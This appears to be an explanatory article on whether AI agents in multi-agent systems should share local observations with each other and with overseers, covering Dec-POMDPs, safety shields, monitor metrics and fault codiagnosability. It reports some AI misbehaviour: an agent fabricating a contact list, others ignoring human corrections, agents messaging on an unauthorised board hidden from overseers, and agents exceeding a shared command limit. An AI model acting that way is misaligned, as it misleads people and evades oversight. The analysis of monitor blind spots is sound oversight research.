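# Should AI agents share their local observations so that they can be overseen?

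## What are local observations, and who can receive them?

A multi-agent system is a group of AI agents that work at the same time and can affect what the others do or know. An agent here is a program that repeatedly plans a step, acts on its surroundings and takes in the result. A large language model or a robot's control software may do the planning. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, points out that a message, a call to a programming interface or a folder that both can read and write can link two agents.

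Each agent receives only part of the information that reaches the system. This part is its local observation, which consists of its sensor readings, the outputs of the tools it calls, the files it opens and the messages others send it. The local observations of all the agents make up the joint observation. Often no single agent has all of it, and neither do the people responsible for the system. Agents can share their observations with one another, and agents or the platform that runs them can share observations with an overseer. These two kinds of sharing have different effects, and a system can have either without the other.

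### Why agents in one system see different things

Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic, can run several copies of the Claude language model as a team. One session leads and assigns tasks. Anthropic says the teammates work independently, "each in its own context window", which is the text a language model can take in at once. If one teammate reads the database code while another runs the tests, only the second sees an error message from a test, unless it sends the message on. Claude Code also offers subagents, which do a narrow job and return a result to the agent that called them. Anthropic lists subagents as cheaper because only a summary of their work goes back into the main context.

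Separating agents' contexts can be useful, so designers sometimes keep information from an agent on purpose. In Anthropic's research system, a lead agent assigns searches to subagents that run in parallel. Anthropic reports that dividing the work this way helps when the material exceeds a single context window, but works poorly when every agent needs the same context. Privacy is another reason to separate contexts. Reid and colleagues recommend a separate context for each task and each client where possible, because language models are poor at tracking who may know what and can repeat one client's data in an answer to another.

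Robots' observations stay local for physical reasons. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013) gives the example of two robots pushing a box together. Communication takes time that they could spend pushing, so between messages each robot can rely only on its own sensors. *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control* (Al-Husseini, Kochenderfer and Wray, 2026) studies a larger team of aircraft and watercraft that carry patients from aid stations to hospitals and can communicate only intermittently.

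A sensor can be limited or noisy. A laser range-finder is limited because it gives no reading for an object outside its field of view, whereas a noisy sensor gives readings that are sometimes wrong. Another agent with a better view can fill a gap completely by sharing what it observes, but sharing a second noisy reading only adds evidence.

### The Dec-POMDP

The standard mathematical model of such a team is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis (2011), in *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs*, define it by these components:

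- a number $n$ of agents and a finite set $S$ of states, each state being one way the team's environment can really be;
- for each agent $i$ a set of actions, so that the team's joint action at any step is $a = \langle a_1, \dots, a_n \rangle$;
- a transition function, which gives the probability $P(s^{t+1} \mid s^t, a^t)$ of the next state, given the present state and the joint action;
- for each agent a set of possible observations, so that the joint observation is $o = \langle o_1, \dots, o_n \rangle$, of which agent $i$ receives only $o_i$;
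- an observation function, which gives the probability $P(o^t \mid a^{t-1}, s^t)$ of each joint observation, given the last joint action and the state it led to;
- a reward $R(s, a)$, a single number for the whole team;
- a horizon $h$, the number of steps, and a probability distribution $b^0$ over starting states.

The word "Markov" refers to the transition function: the next state depends on the present state and actions and on nothing earlier. The agents, however, do not see the state, so they do have reason to remember. What agent $i$ has to go on at step $t$ is its own history of observations and actions, which starts with a first observation and grows by one action and one observation at each step,

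$$\tau_i^0 = (o_i^0), \qquad \tau_i^t = (\tau_i^{t-1}, a_i^{t-1}, o_i^t),$$

and its policy $\pi_i$ is a rule that maps this history to an action, or to a probability for each action. The planning problem is to find the set of policies $\pi = \langle \pi_1, \dots, \pi_n \rangle$ with the highest expected total reward,

$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi, b^0}\big[R(s^0, a^0) + R(s^1, a^1) + \dots + R(s^{h-1}, a^{h-1})\big],$$

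where the subscripts mean that the team follows $\pi$ from a starting state drawn from $b^0$.

A planner may work out all the policies together beforehand, with the entire model in view. The agents then carry them out separately. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) expresses that restriction in one line, by writing the team's policy as a product:

$$\pi(a^t \mid \tau^t) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \pi_i(a_i^t \mid \tau_i^t).$$

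Each factor contains only one agent's history, so agent 2's observations can influence agent 1 only if agent 1's own observations contain some trace of them.

Al-Husseini and colleagues compare the Dec-POMDP with the multiagent POMDP, in which agents immediately share every action and observation. The two models have the same components and differ only in their histories and policies. In the multiagent POMDP, a single policy can choose the joint action based on the joint observations. Sharing therefore changes what the choice of action can depend on without changing the world itself. Pynadath and Tambe (2011) make the same distinction in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*, where a message changes its recipients' beliefs but does not directly change the state of the world. They acknowledge that this distinction is sometimes blurry in practice.

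Pooling the agents' observations may not reveal the state. When the joint observation always identifies it, researchers call the problem jointly or collectively observable. The decentralised tiger problem, a common test problem, lacks this property. Two agents face two doors, one with a tiger behind it and one with treasure. Each agent that listens has an 85% chance of hearing the tiger on the correct side, independently of the other, so both hear it correctly only about 72% of the time. Sharing what they hear helps, but they can still be wrong. Oliehoek and colleagues also note that an agent that opens the wrong door incurs the penalty without observing it, because in a Dec-POMDP the reward is not part of what agents see. This matters for oversight because a team can do damage that does not appear in any agent's local observations.

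The model has two gaps for studying oversight. All the agents pursue one shared reward, which excludes an agent that has its own goal or that an attacker has taken over. The model also has no overseer, though researchers can add one as an extra agent whose observations are whatever the other agents or the platform send it.

### The file-transfer example

In a hypothetical company, two agents handle file transfers. Agent A sees whether a file holds private data, which 10% of files do. Agent B sees whether the destination is public, which 10% of destinations are. The two facts are independent, so knowing one gives no hint of the other. A transfer is harmful only if it sends private data to a public destination, which happens in 1% of transfers.

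Neither agent can recognise a harmful transfer from its own observation, because a private file may be going to a colleague and a public destination may be receiving a press release. The joint observation is enough to tell whether any transfer is harmful. Real systems will seldom be this simple. In particular, the example assumes that whether a file is private is independent of whether its destination is public, but staff who handle private files might well avoid public destinations.

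### What agents can share, and with whom

"Sharing observations" can mean several things. The survey part of *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026) describes learned agents that send each other observations, intentions or estimates of how valuable an action is. Sometimes the agents also learn what to put in their messages during training. The table shows the useful distinctions for language-model agents, using Agents A and B as examples.

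| Content | In the file-transfer example | What the recipient should bear in mind |
|---|---|---|
| Raw observation | The text of the file; the full address of the destination | The recipient can judge for itself, but the volume is large and the private data travels too |
| Summary | "A spreadsheet of staff salaries" | The sender chose what to leave out |
| Conclusion | "This file holds private data" | Short, but the recipient has to rely on the sender's judgement |
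| Action log | "Agent B opened a connection to the destination" | A record of what an agent did, without the evidence it acted on |
| Reasoning | The text that Agent A generated before it classified the file | Possible grounds for the action, which may not be the real ones |

Reid and colleagues caution that the intermediate reasoning text a language model produces can differ from the strategy it then acts on. They still consider this text one of the best available ways to understand an agent's decision. They also propose logging each message together with what each agent inferred from it, so that an investigator can find where an error entered.

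Agents can send any of their local observations to each other over a peer channel. Maisonhaute and colleagues distinguish the main layouts: agents can broadcast to everyone, send messages along a fixed or changing network of neighbours, or each pick their own recipients. Broadcasting gives every agent the most information, but also the most irrelevant messages to process.

A monitor channel carries agents' observations and actions to an overseer, which may be an automated monitor, a human or both. Either the agents report this material or the platform records it. Reporting depends on the agent being both accurate and willing. Recording avoids that dependence and is often possible. Chan's *Visibility into AI Agents* notes that the companies that run agents for users tend to have access to all of an agent's inputs and outputs, though privacy may keep them from looking. They don't have this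 access when people run agents on their own hardware.

An agent can share its observations with other agents and with humans in the same place. Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* recommends that people and agents work in shared threads, so that humans can also see the messages agents send each other, though they may not read them.

### Why a peer channel is not yet oversight

Suppose Agent A tells Agent B that a file holds private data, and B can see that the destination is public. B can now recognise that the transfer would be harmful. If B stops, the peer channel has prevented the harm without an overseer, which is a good reason to build such channels. But if B carries on, through error or because it puts finishing the job first, the person responsible for the system has learned nothing from the exchange.

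Peer channels can also spread a mistake. Reid and colleagues retell a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which language-model agents from several companies work together. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. When o3 asked for the list, a Claude Sonnet agent created an empty file with a fitting name in the shared file system, and agents that later came across the file treated it as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for the list for four days while humans repeatedly told them it didn't exist. The shared folder acted as a peer channel, so the belief could spread without anyone sending a message. Readable monitoring of changes to the shared files and chat would have added a monitor channel over this peer channel, and Reid and colleagues think it would have flagged the file as odd because it had no source.

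The humans in the AI Village knew what the agents were looking for. At OpenAI in 2026, however, agents exchanged messages on an unauthorised board and knew things their overseers did not.

The reverse is also possible. If the platform copies both agents' observations to a monitor but lets A and B exchange nothing, only the overseer can recognise the harmful transfer. This provides oversight but gives up whatever coordination the agents would have managed between themselves.

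### Detecting, tracing and intervening

Oversight consists of detecting harmful behaviour, tracing it to its source and intervening in time, and each of these needs different information.

To detect a harmful transfer, a monitor needs the facts that make it harmful, in one place and matched to the same transfer. A file's status in one log and a destination's status in another are of little use if the monitor can't link them, so watching each agent carefully may not be enough. Chan argues that a monitor for a group of agents that produces harmful feedback loops has to take account of the group's collective activity.

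Tracing requires a record of who did what, in what order, and based on which inputs. Two running copies of the same model need separate identifiers so that an investigator can tell them apart. Tracing can still fail if the record has gaps, or if the record is complete but the decisive step is hard to identify. Reid and colleagues add that there may be no decisive step, because the harm came from many actions that were each reasonable. The file-transfer example comes close to this case. Releasing a private file is often fine, and so is sending something to a public address, so an investigator who looks for the one agent at fault may find none.

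An overseer who wants to intervene has to know which agent to stop while stopping it still helps. A complete log that arrives the next morning is adequate for tracing what happened but too late for intervening. The overseer also needs the authority to halt an agent, withdraw its access to tools or roll back its work, and a way to reach any subagents it has started, which may otherwise keep running. Some of this can be automated with a shield, a component that blocks any action that could lead to a violation of a stated safety rule. Without such powers, information does little to help an overseer intervene. A proof by Bernstein and colleagues happens to contain the extreme case. They add to a team an agent whose observation alone determines the full state, but which has only one action available and no effect on states or rewards. They note that the team's new decision problem is essentially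 the same as the old one.

Three measures describe how well a monitor detects:

- The catch rate is the share of harmful cases in which the monitor raises an alarm, $P(\text{alarm} \mid \text{harmful})$.
- The false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases in which it raises an alarm, $P(\text{alarm} \mid \text{harmless})$.
- Precision is the share of alarms that are right, $P(\text{harmful} \mid \text{alarm})$.

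None of the three is sufficient alone. A monitor that raises an alarm at every transfer catches every harmful one but is useless. Precision, unlike the other two, depends on how common harm is. Where harmless cases vastly outnumber harmful ones, even a low false alarm rate can fill the review queue with false alarms, and human reviewers who face a long queue tend to approve by reflex. Reid and colleagues therefore suggest testing the reviewers along with the software, by inserting known failures among the requests and counting how many the reviewers catch under a normal workload.

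## What is lost when each agent acts only on what it sees?

In the file-transfer example, suppose Agent A alone has to guarantee that no private data reaches a public destination. A can't see destinations, so it has to refuse every private file. That blocks 10% of transfers to stop the 1% that are harmful, so nine refusals in ten are needless. If A released private files instead, one in ten of them would leak. If Agent B shares the destinations it sees, A can block only the harmful 1% and allow the rest.

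Agent B could give the same guarantee by refusing every public destination, which would again block 10% of transfers. The agents do worst when each guards against the harm without relying on the other. A transfer then goes through only if the file is not private and the destination is not public, which happens 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time. The other 19% of transfers are blocked, 18 out of every 19 of them needlessly. Agreeing beforehand on which agent will refuse transfers cuts the blocked share from 19% to 10% without any messages while the agents work, but only sharing observations cuts it to 1%.

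### Why planning is harder without messages

Bernstein and colleagues proved that deciding whether a team of at least two agents in a Dec-POMDP has policies that reach a given expected reward over a finite horizon is NEXP-complete. NEXP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in time that grows exponentially with the problem's size, and "complete" means that the problem is as hard as any in the class. No algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time, which grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size.

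An agent with two possible observations and two actions at each step has 30 possible observation histories over four steps, and so about a billion deterministic policies. Two such agents have about $10^{18}$ pairs of policies. The number of policies doesn't explain why finding the best pair is hard, because a single controller that received both agents' observations would have even more to choose from. That controller can work backwards from the last step and pick the best joint action for each joint history separately, since it can calculate the probability of every state from the history and it controls both agents' actions.

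An agent that acts alone also has to guess what its partner has seen. After history $\tau_1$, agent 1 has to rate an action $a_1$ by an average over everything it doesn't know:

$$Q_1(\tau_1, a_1) = \sum_{s,\,\tau_2} P(s, \tau_2 \mid \tau_1)\; Q\big(s, \tau_1, \tau_2, a_1, \pi_2(\tau_2)\big).$$

Here $Q$ is the team's expected reward from this step on, and $\pi_2(\tau_2)$ is what agent 2 will do after a history that agent 1 hasn't seen. A good policy for agent 2 depends in the same way on what agent 1 would do after every history that agent 2 can't rule out, so the planner has to settle many of these choices together. In the file-transfer example, A's best treatment of a private file depends on whether B would stop a transfer to a public destination, and B's best treatment of a public destination depends on whether A would already have stopped a private file.

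Pynadath and Tambe worked out how much messages help a team, assuming that messages arrive instantly and without errors. They prove that if sending messages also carries no penalty, a team whose members always send their full and true observations can do at least as well as under any other communication policy, including silence and lying. Agents that have all the team's observations can work out what they would have known under the other policy and act in the same way. With all observations pooled, planning for the team is no harder than planning for one agent. The table gives their results. P-complete problems can be solved in polynomial time. NP-complete problems have solutions that are quick to check, though perhaps not to find. PSPACE-complete problems need a moderate amount of memory but possibly a very long time.

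| What the agents see | No messages, or messages that may cost something | Free messages |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent alone can identify the state | P-complete | P-complete |
| Only the joint observation identifies the state | NEXP-complete | P-complete |
| Even the joint observation leaves doubt | NEXP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Nobody observes anything | NP-complete | NP-complete |

Messages make no difference in the top and bottom rows, because the agents have nothing to tell each other. The file-transfer example belongs in the second row, where free messages help most.

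These classes measure how hard planning is in the worst case, which is different from how well the team does. Pynadath and Tambe give the example of a team that loses all its sensors, which makes its planning problem easier but lowers its expected reward. Their result about honest messages also depends on the agents sharing a reward, because an agent with a goal of its own could gain by lying.

### Central shields

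An overseer may care less about the best possible plan than about keeping the team out of certain states. A shield can enforce such a rule. ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, built central shields for agents that learn by trial and error. At each step:

1. Every agent proposes an action, and the shield receives the joint action together with the joint state.
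2. If the joint action could lead to a violation, the shield substitutes a safe one that changes as few agents' actions as possible.
3. Any agent whose action the shield has changed receives a penalty, from which it can learn to propose something else.

The designers have to compute the shield beforehand, from a rough model of the environment and a formal statement of the safety rule. They model the problem as a game in which the environment determines what the agents face and the agents respond with a joint action. Solving the game gives the set of states from which the agents can stay safe forever, and a joint action is safe if it keeps them inside that set. In one example, two agents move along a row of cells and the model records only the distance between them. If they are next to each other and the right-hand agent tries to move left while the other stays, the shield makes both stay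 and penalises the right-hand agent.

A central shield is a monitor channel that can also intervene. It receives all the agents' states and proposed actions before any agent acts, and the agents don't need to communicate with each other. In the file-transfer example, it would block exactly the harmful 1%.

The computation needed for a central shield grows exponentially with the number of agents. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues therefore also built factored shields, each of which covers part of the joint state space and whichever agents are in that part. They tested both designs on six problems in grid worlds and a navigation task. Both kept the agents safe during learning without making the learned policies worse, and the factored shields could handle more agents. Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling object in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) that factoring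 does little to reduce the computation when many agents interact at once.

### Dividing a shield between agents that cannot talk

A shield that checks joint actions needs to know what every agent is about to do. In *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Melcer, Amato and Tripakis showed how to divide a central shield into local ones that work without agents communicating their intended actions. Each agent gets its own list of permitted actions, and every combination of the agents' permitted actions has to be safe. They call a shield with this property Cartesian because the permitted joint actions form a Cartesian product, in which every permitted choice by one agent is paired with every permitted choice by the others.

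Take two robots at a crossing that has room for one. Each can go or wait, and they collide only if both go. The safe joint actions, with robot 1's choice first, are

$$C = \{(\text{wait}, \text{wait}),\ (\text{go}, \text{wait}),\ (\text{wait}, \text{go})\}.$$

A central shield can permit all of these. Local shields need a list $D_1$ for robot 1 and a list $D_2$ for robot 2 such that $D_1 \times D_2 \subseteq C$. If both lists contain "go", the product contains the collision, so one robot has to give up "go" altogether. The procedure of Melcer and colleagues would run as follows:

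1. Pick any safe joint action to start with, say (wait, wait).
2. Try adding "go" to robot 1's list. The only new combination is (go, wait), which is safe, so the procedure adds it.
3. Try adding "go" to robot 2's list. The new combinations are (wait, go) and (go, go). The second is a collision, so the procedure rejects the addition.

Robot 1 now has the right of way, and robot 2 has to wait while robot 1 is at the crossing. The joint action (wait, go) is safe, but the local shields forbid it because robot 2 can't determine whether robot 1 will wait. This is a loss if robot 2's task is urgent and robot 1's isn't. If the procedure had started with (wait, go), robot 2 would have got the right of way instead.

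Local shields must also keep track of the situation without seeing what the other agents did. Melcer and colleagues call shields that can do this unambiguous. In their example, each agent controls a water valve and can see the flow through every valve but not the other valves' settings. A valve with no flow may be closed, or it may be open with no water moving through it at that moment. A local shield can't always determine which is true, even when its next decision depends on it. The procedure therefore also rejects any action that would leave such a doubt.

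Melcer and colleagues trained agents under central and local shields on several collision-avoidance tasks. The local shields allowed no violations, and the agents collected about as much reward as those under a central shield. A poster by Melcer (2024) also reports no collisions in a grid world, compared with thousands during training without a shield. A proof guarantees that there will be no collisions whenever the model of the environment is right, so the rewards are more informative. They suggest that agents in these tasks seldom needed the joint actions that the local shields forbade, perhaps because agents only occasionally compete for the same space.

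### When the agents see different things

The 2022 method has a condition that rules out the file-transfer example: all agents have to see the same safety-relevant facts. Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2024), in *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments*, dropped this condition. For each state $q$ they choose a list of permitted actions $A_i^q$ for every agent $i$, so that all combinations are safe in that state. An agent that receives the observation $o_i$ doesn't know which state it is in, so it may take only the actions on its list for every state that could have produced the observation:

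$$D_i(o_i) = \bigcap_{q \,:\, o_i \text{ possible in } q} A_i^q.$$

If this intersection is empty, the agent has no permitted action and the choice of lists has failed. Melcer and colleagues give an example with two agents and two states. The agents have to pick the same action in one state and opposite actions in the other, but only agent 1 can tell the states apart. If the designers fix agent 1's action, agent 2 can't know whether to match it or oppose it. If they fix agent 2's action instead, agent 1 can do whichever the state requires. So it can matter a great deal whose action is fixed, and here the designers should fix the action of the agent that sees less.

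The number of possible choices grows exponentially with the number of states, so Melcer and colleagues search them with a SAT solver, a program that looks for true and false values that satisfy a logical formula. The general problem of controlling agents with different observations is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can solve every case, and their method sometimes fails to find a shield where one might exist. They report that the method prevented violations in more environments than earlier shields could handle, and in many of these it did so without lowering the agents' task performance.

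*Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Yang and Yoshida, 2026) measures how the agents' field of view affects what they give up to stay safe. Two or three agents had to reach their targets on a 4 × 4 grid with nine obstacles and seven free cells. Each agent saw the cells within a certain radius and a rough direction to its own target, and it chose at random among the actions that its local shield permitted. The table gives the results for a permissive shield, which allows as many moves as the method can show to be safe. "Shield failure" means that the shield could not offer an agent any action that was guaranteed to be safe.

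| Agents | Radius of view | Shield | Collision | Shield failure | All targets reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | – | None | 72.7% | 0% | 27.3% |
| 2 | 0 | Permissive | 0% | 32.5% | 29.5% |
| 2 | 1 | Permissive | 0% | 0% | 90.6% |
| 2 | 2 | Permissive | 0% | 0% | 92.9% |
| 3 | – | None | 96.9% | 0% | 3.1% |
| 3 | 1 | Permissive | 0% | 41.4% | 25.6% |
| 3 | 2 | Permissive | 0% | 2.2% | 53.3% |

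With a shield, limited sight led to unfinished tasks and shield failures, but not to collisions. Two agents got almost all the benefit of sight from seeing the adjacent cells, while three agents gained a lot from seeing further. Yang and Yoshida also tried a more cautious shield that mostly keeps the agents in place. It also prevented every collision, but two agents reached their targets only about 5% of the time. The grids are tiny and the agents move at random, so the exact figures won't carry over to other settings. The agents didn't share any information, but a message from a neighbour about its position would supply much of what a wider view does.

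### What agreements can recover

Agents that see nothing useful can sometimes stay safe by following a fixed plan. In another of Yang and Yoshida's examples, two agents can't see their surroundings at all, so a shield that reacts only to the current observation can't help them. The designers know the starting positions and write down a sequence of three safe arrangements, and each local shield tracks its place in the sequence. This works because nothing unexpected can happen. A model checker, a program that examines every possible run of a system, confirmed that the agents never collide and the shields never fail.

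Brorholt and colleagues coordinate agents through guarantees instead of scripts. They consider a line of ten cars, in which the front car drives freely and each of the others sees its own speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between them. Every gap has to stay above zero and below 200 metres. A car with others behind it can't guarantee this on its own, because the car behind might hit it, and after a crash it can no longer control the gap in front. Brorholt and colleagues point out that showing it the gap behind doesn't help. It needs a guarantee that the car behind will not hit it. That car's shield, which blocks unsafe actions, can provide this without the cars exchanging messages on the road. By building the shields in order, so that each can rely on the guarantees already given, they cut the computation time in their case studies from hours to seconds.

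Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, allow promises that depend on each other in a circle. They start from the same structure as the crossing, with two agents, two actions each, and one forbidden combination. If each agent may take only actions that are safe whatever the other does, both have to wait. But if agent 2 promises always to wait, agent 1 can go. A contract is a set of such promises, one for each agent, and a program checks the whole contract at once to verify that the promises together imply the safety rule. While the agents learn their task, a selection procedure tries out the contracts that pass and favours those that bring the team more reward. Adalat and colleagues prove that this can recover the best safe policy, provided that the library of contracts can express it.

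A contract can therefore give the right of way to the robot that usually needs it more, but it can't respond to a fact that only the other robot has just observed. In the file-transfer example, Agent A has a list of files it lets through, Agent B has a list of destinations it lets through, and a transfer happens if both approve. To prevent every harmful transfer, either A must leave private files off its list or B must leave public destinations off its list. Either choice blocks 10% of transfers. No contract, script or right of way can lower that figure, because the agents lack an observation, which an agreement can't supply. The agents in the line of cars have the observations they need but lack an agreement.

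Language-model agents can also break a joint limit that all of them can see. *Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026) describes a team of three agents, a planner, an executor and a verifier, that may run at most 20 commands in total. The team exceeded the limit in all five runs. When Heng showed the agents a live count, they still exceeded it in four runs out of five. When the software that executes the commands kept the count and blocked the 21st, every run stopped at exactly 20. That software acts as a central shield. Heng's alternative is to give each agent a fixed quota. This amounts to a contract, with the usual drawback that one agent can't use what another leaves over. Five runs per condition are very few, but they suggest that showing agents the correct count is no substitute for enforcing the limit.

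Local shields also assume that every agent follows the protocol, and they send nothing to the overseer, who doesn't learn that an agent tried something dangerous or that a shield stopped it. *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis) notes that earlier shields needed an approximate model of the environment and a safety rule known in advance. It proposes learning shields without either, but only for cooperative agents that see everything. The guarantees are harder to obtain for agents that send emails and edit files in an office than for agents in a grid world, because nobody is likely to have a complete model of the office.

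### What a partner's information is worth to a household robot

Most everyday tasks have no strict safety rule, and an agent that lacks information simply wastes effort. Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues (2026), in *Observe, Share, or Predict?*, measured this waste in simulated homes. A robot and a simulated human, each run by its own copy of the same language model, carry out chores such as moving plates from the dining table to the kitchen. Both know the layout of the house but have to find the objects. They can't send each other messages. The researchers varied what each agent learned when the two were in the same room:

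- With partner observation, an agent sees what its partner is doing, such as picking up an apple, along with the objects in the partner's view at that moment.
- With object exchange, the two agents pool everything they know about where objects are and what state they are in. The pooled facts carry no label to show who contributed them.

They ran every combination on 1,000 tasks with four language models. The table gives the share of tasks completed and the average number of simulator steps.

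| Information | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own view only | 60.9%; 4,214 | 76.0%; 3,056 | 80.4%; 4,118 | 82.3%; 3,857 |
| Object exchange | 54.3%; 4,914 | 76.9%; 3,041 | 79.9%; 3,081 | 82.2%; 2,951 |
| Partner observation | 58.8%; 4,022 | 76.2%; 3,425 | 81.2%; 3,193 | 83.6%; 3,112 |
| Both | 62.3%; 3,781 | 77.5%; 3,095 | 81.1%; 2,911 | 82.4%; 2,794 |

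Giving Gemini and DeepSeek both kinds of information cut the number of steps by more than a quarter and hardly changed the success rate. Much of the saving came at the end of the task. The robot usually finished its share first, while the simulated human still had things to clean or switch on, and shared information shortened the time the human worked alone. Partner observation also reduced unnecessary moves of objects. For DeepSeek, the measure of wasted effort fell from 38.2% to 28.1%. Each figure comes from a single run, and the success rates have a standard error of 1.2 to 1.6 percentage points, so most of the differences in success within a column could be chance.

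The smallest model is the exception. Object exchange alone lowered its success rate by more than six points and made it slower. Szlatincsán and colleagues suspect that it couldn't infer why objects had moved or appeared in its records, and so repeated work its partner had already done. Adding partner observation removed the problem. This result is consistent with Pynadath and Tambe's proof that full sharing never hurts, because the proof assumes a team that makes the best possible use of what it receives. Real agents may not, so the form of a message can matter as much as its content.

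Predicting a partner's actions was a poor substitute for seeing them. In half of the 32 runs, the researchers also told each agent to predict its partner's next action before choosing its own. This lowered the success rate by 2.1 to 7.1 points in 15 of the 16 comparisons. The agents seem to have acted on their guesses, so a subtask could stay undone because each expected the other to do it. For DeepSeek, the drop shrank from 7.1 points when the agents shared nothing to 2.4 when they had both kinds of information.

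The exchange in this experiment cost nothing, took no time and introduced no errors, so the savings are an upper limit for a real channel with costs and delays.

### What sharing cannot add

Even perfect sharing has a ceiling. If two states of the world produce the same joint observation, the agents can't tell them apart, however much they talk. Heng states this as a theorem. Let $X_o$ be the set of states that could lie behind the joint observation $o$, and let $C(x)$ be the actions that are valid in state $x$. A rule that always picks a valid action exists if and only if

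$$\bigcap_{x \in X_o} C(x) \neq \varnothing \quad \text{for every joint observation } o.$$

In words, all the states that look alike have to share at least one valid action. If $k$ states look alike and no action is valid in more than one of them, even a team that picks at random succeeds with probability at most $1/k$ in the worst case. Messages don't change this, because the agents compute them from what they have already observed. Heng credits the idea to earlier work on distributed computing and reinforcement learning.

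The same condition applies to Agent A acting alone. When A sees a private file, it cannot tell whether the destination is public. If only safety counts, refusing is valid in both cases, so A can guarantee safety. If refusing a harmless transfer also counts as invalid, no action is valid in both cases, so no rule based only on what A sees is always right. With B's observation, A could tell the cases apart.

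Heng also tested the ceiling on a language model. In each of 40 tasks, three teams had committed, reverted and re-applied changes to a shared setting, and the model had to work out which version was in force. It solved all 40 when it could see the last event. When that event was hidden, three different histories produced the same log, so a guess would be right a third of the time. With longer reasoning, majority votes and separate reviewer roles, the model got between 12 and 17 answers right, none of these scores significantly better than chance. Adding one sentence that stated the missing event brought the score back to 40. The theorem predicts this outcome if the log contains no other clue, so the experiment mainly confirms that it contained none.

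Suppose that publishing private data is acceptable when the person concerned has agreed, and that neither A nor B can see the consent forms. Even if the two agents share everything they know, they must still choose between refusing legitimate transfers and risking harmful ones. Only a new observation helps, such as checking the register of consents. Heng's analysis treats the result of a tool call as such an observation, and the call is useful if it separates states that need different actions. An overseer that receives only the agents' observations also can't distinguish more states than the agents could together, but it may be able to if it also reads records they never see, such as the register or the platform's logs.

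## What can a monitor detect only by viewing several agents together?

A company can give each agent its own monitor, which reads only that agent's trace. This is simple to run and keeps clients' data separate, but some faults leave no sign in any single trace, so no monitor of this kind can detect them. Control engineers, who often have to find faults from partial sensor readings, have an exact test for whether a fault is of this kind.

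### One record or all of them

Engineers model a system as a finite set of states, with events that move it from one state to another, and call this a discrete-event system. A run is a sequence of events. Each site, which could be an agent's trace or the log of one tool, records only some of the events. No site records the fault itself, so a monitor has to infer it. In *The Complexity of Codiagnosability for Discrete Event and Timed Systems*, Cassez (2010) describes a monitor that must use the model and a record of events to report whether a faulty run produced that record.

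Let $P_i(s)$ be the record that site $i$ keeps of a run $s$, which consists of the events the site can see, in order, with everything else deleted. Let $P(s)$ be the combined record, which contains every event that at least one site sees, also in order. A fault is

- jointly diagnosable within $D$ steps if the combined record reveals it by then: once $D$ steps have passed since the fault in a run $s$, no fault-free run $t$ has $P(t) = P(s)$;
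- codiagnosable within $D$ steps if one site's record reveals it by then: for every such run $s$ there is a site $i$ for which no fault-free run $t$ has $P_i(t) = P_i(s)$.

Joint diagnosability is ordinary diagnosability applied to the agents' merged record. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, traces the ordinary notion to work by Sampath and colleagues in 1995. Qiu and Kumar (2006), in *Decentralized failure diagnosis of discrete event systems*, defined codiagnosability for diagnosers that communicate neither with each other nor with a coordinator. If a fault is jointly diagnosable but not codiagnosable, a monitor that reads the merged record can catch every case without false alarms, but separate monitors that each raise their own alarm can't. Sharing is then necessary, but the agents can share with a monitor alone rather than with each other.

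A fault is not codiagnosable if there is a faulty run and, for every site, a fault-free run that looks the same there. Tripakis and Rudie (2021) point out in *Decentralized Observation of Discrete-Event Systems*, for a closely related condition, that the fault-free runs can differ from site to site. In the file-transfer example, each agent's trace of a harmful transfer has an innocent explanation, and only a monitor with both traces can notice that the two explanations contradict each other.

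The time limit $D$ matters because a fault can be certain to be detected eventually, with no limit on how long detection takes. In one of Bollig's examples, the system looks normal for an arbitrarily long time after an error and then produces a sign that only an error can cause. Even detection by a fixed deadline may be too late for an overseer who wants to intervene. *Decentralized Diagnosis of Event-Driven Systems for Safely Reacting to Failures* therefore defines a stricter condition, safe-codiagnosability, which requires at least one diagnoser to detect the fault before the system breaks its safety rule.

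Agents may need to share observations to confirm that no error has happened, even when they can detect errors without sharing. In another of Bollig's examples, every error produces a signal at one of two sites. The site that receives the signal can detect the error immediately. A site that receives nothing can't rule out that the other has just received the signal, so neither can confirm alone that no error has happened.

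### Approval and payment

In another hypothetical company, every purchase needs approval before payment. One agent handles approvals at site 1, another makes payments at site 2, and each site's log contains only its own events.

| What happened | Log at site 1 | Log at site 2 | Combined record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval, then payment | approval | payment | approval, payment |
| Payment, then approval | approval | payment | payment, approval |

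Both local logs are the same in the two cases. Whatever rule a detector at either site follows, it raises an alarm equally often in both:

$$P(\text{alarm} \mid \text{payment first}) = P(\text{alarm} \mid \text{approval first}).$$

Its catch rate therefore equals its false alarm rate, so it does no better than flagging purchases at random. For example, if it flags a tenth of all purchases, it catches a tenth of the reversed ones. If one purchase in a hundred is reversed, one alarm in a hundred is right, no matter how many alarms the detector raises. Neither a more capable model nor a second detector at the other site can improve on this.

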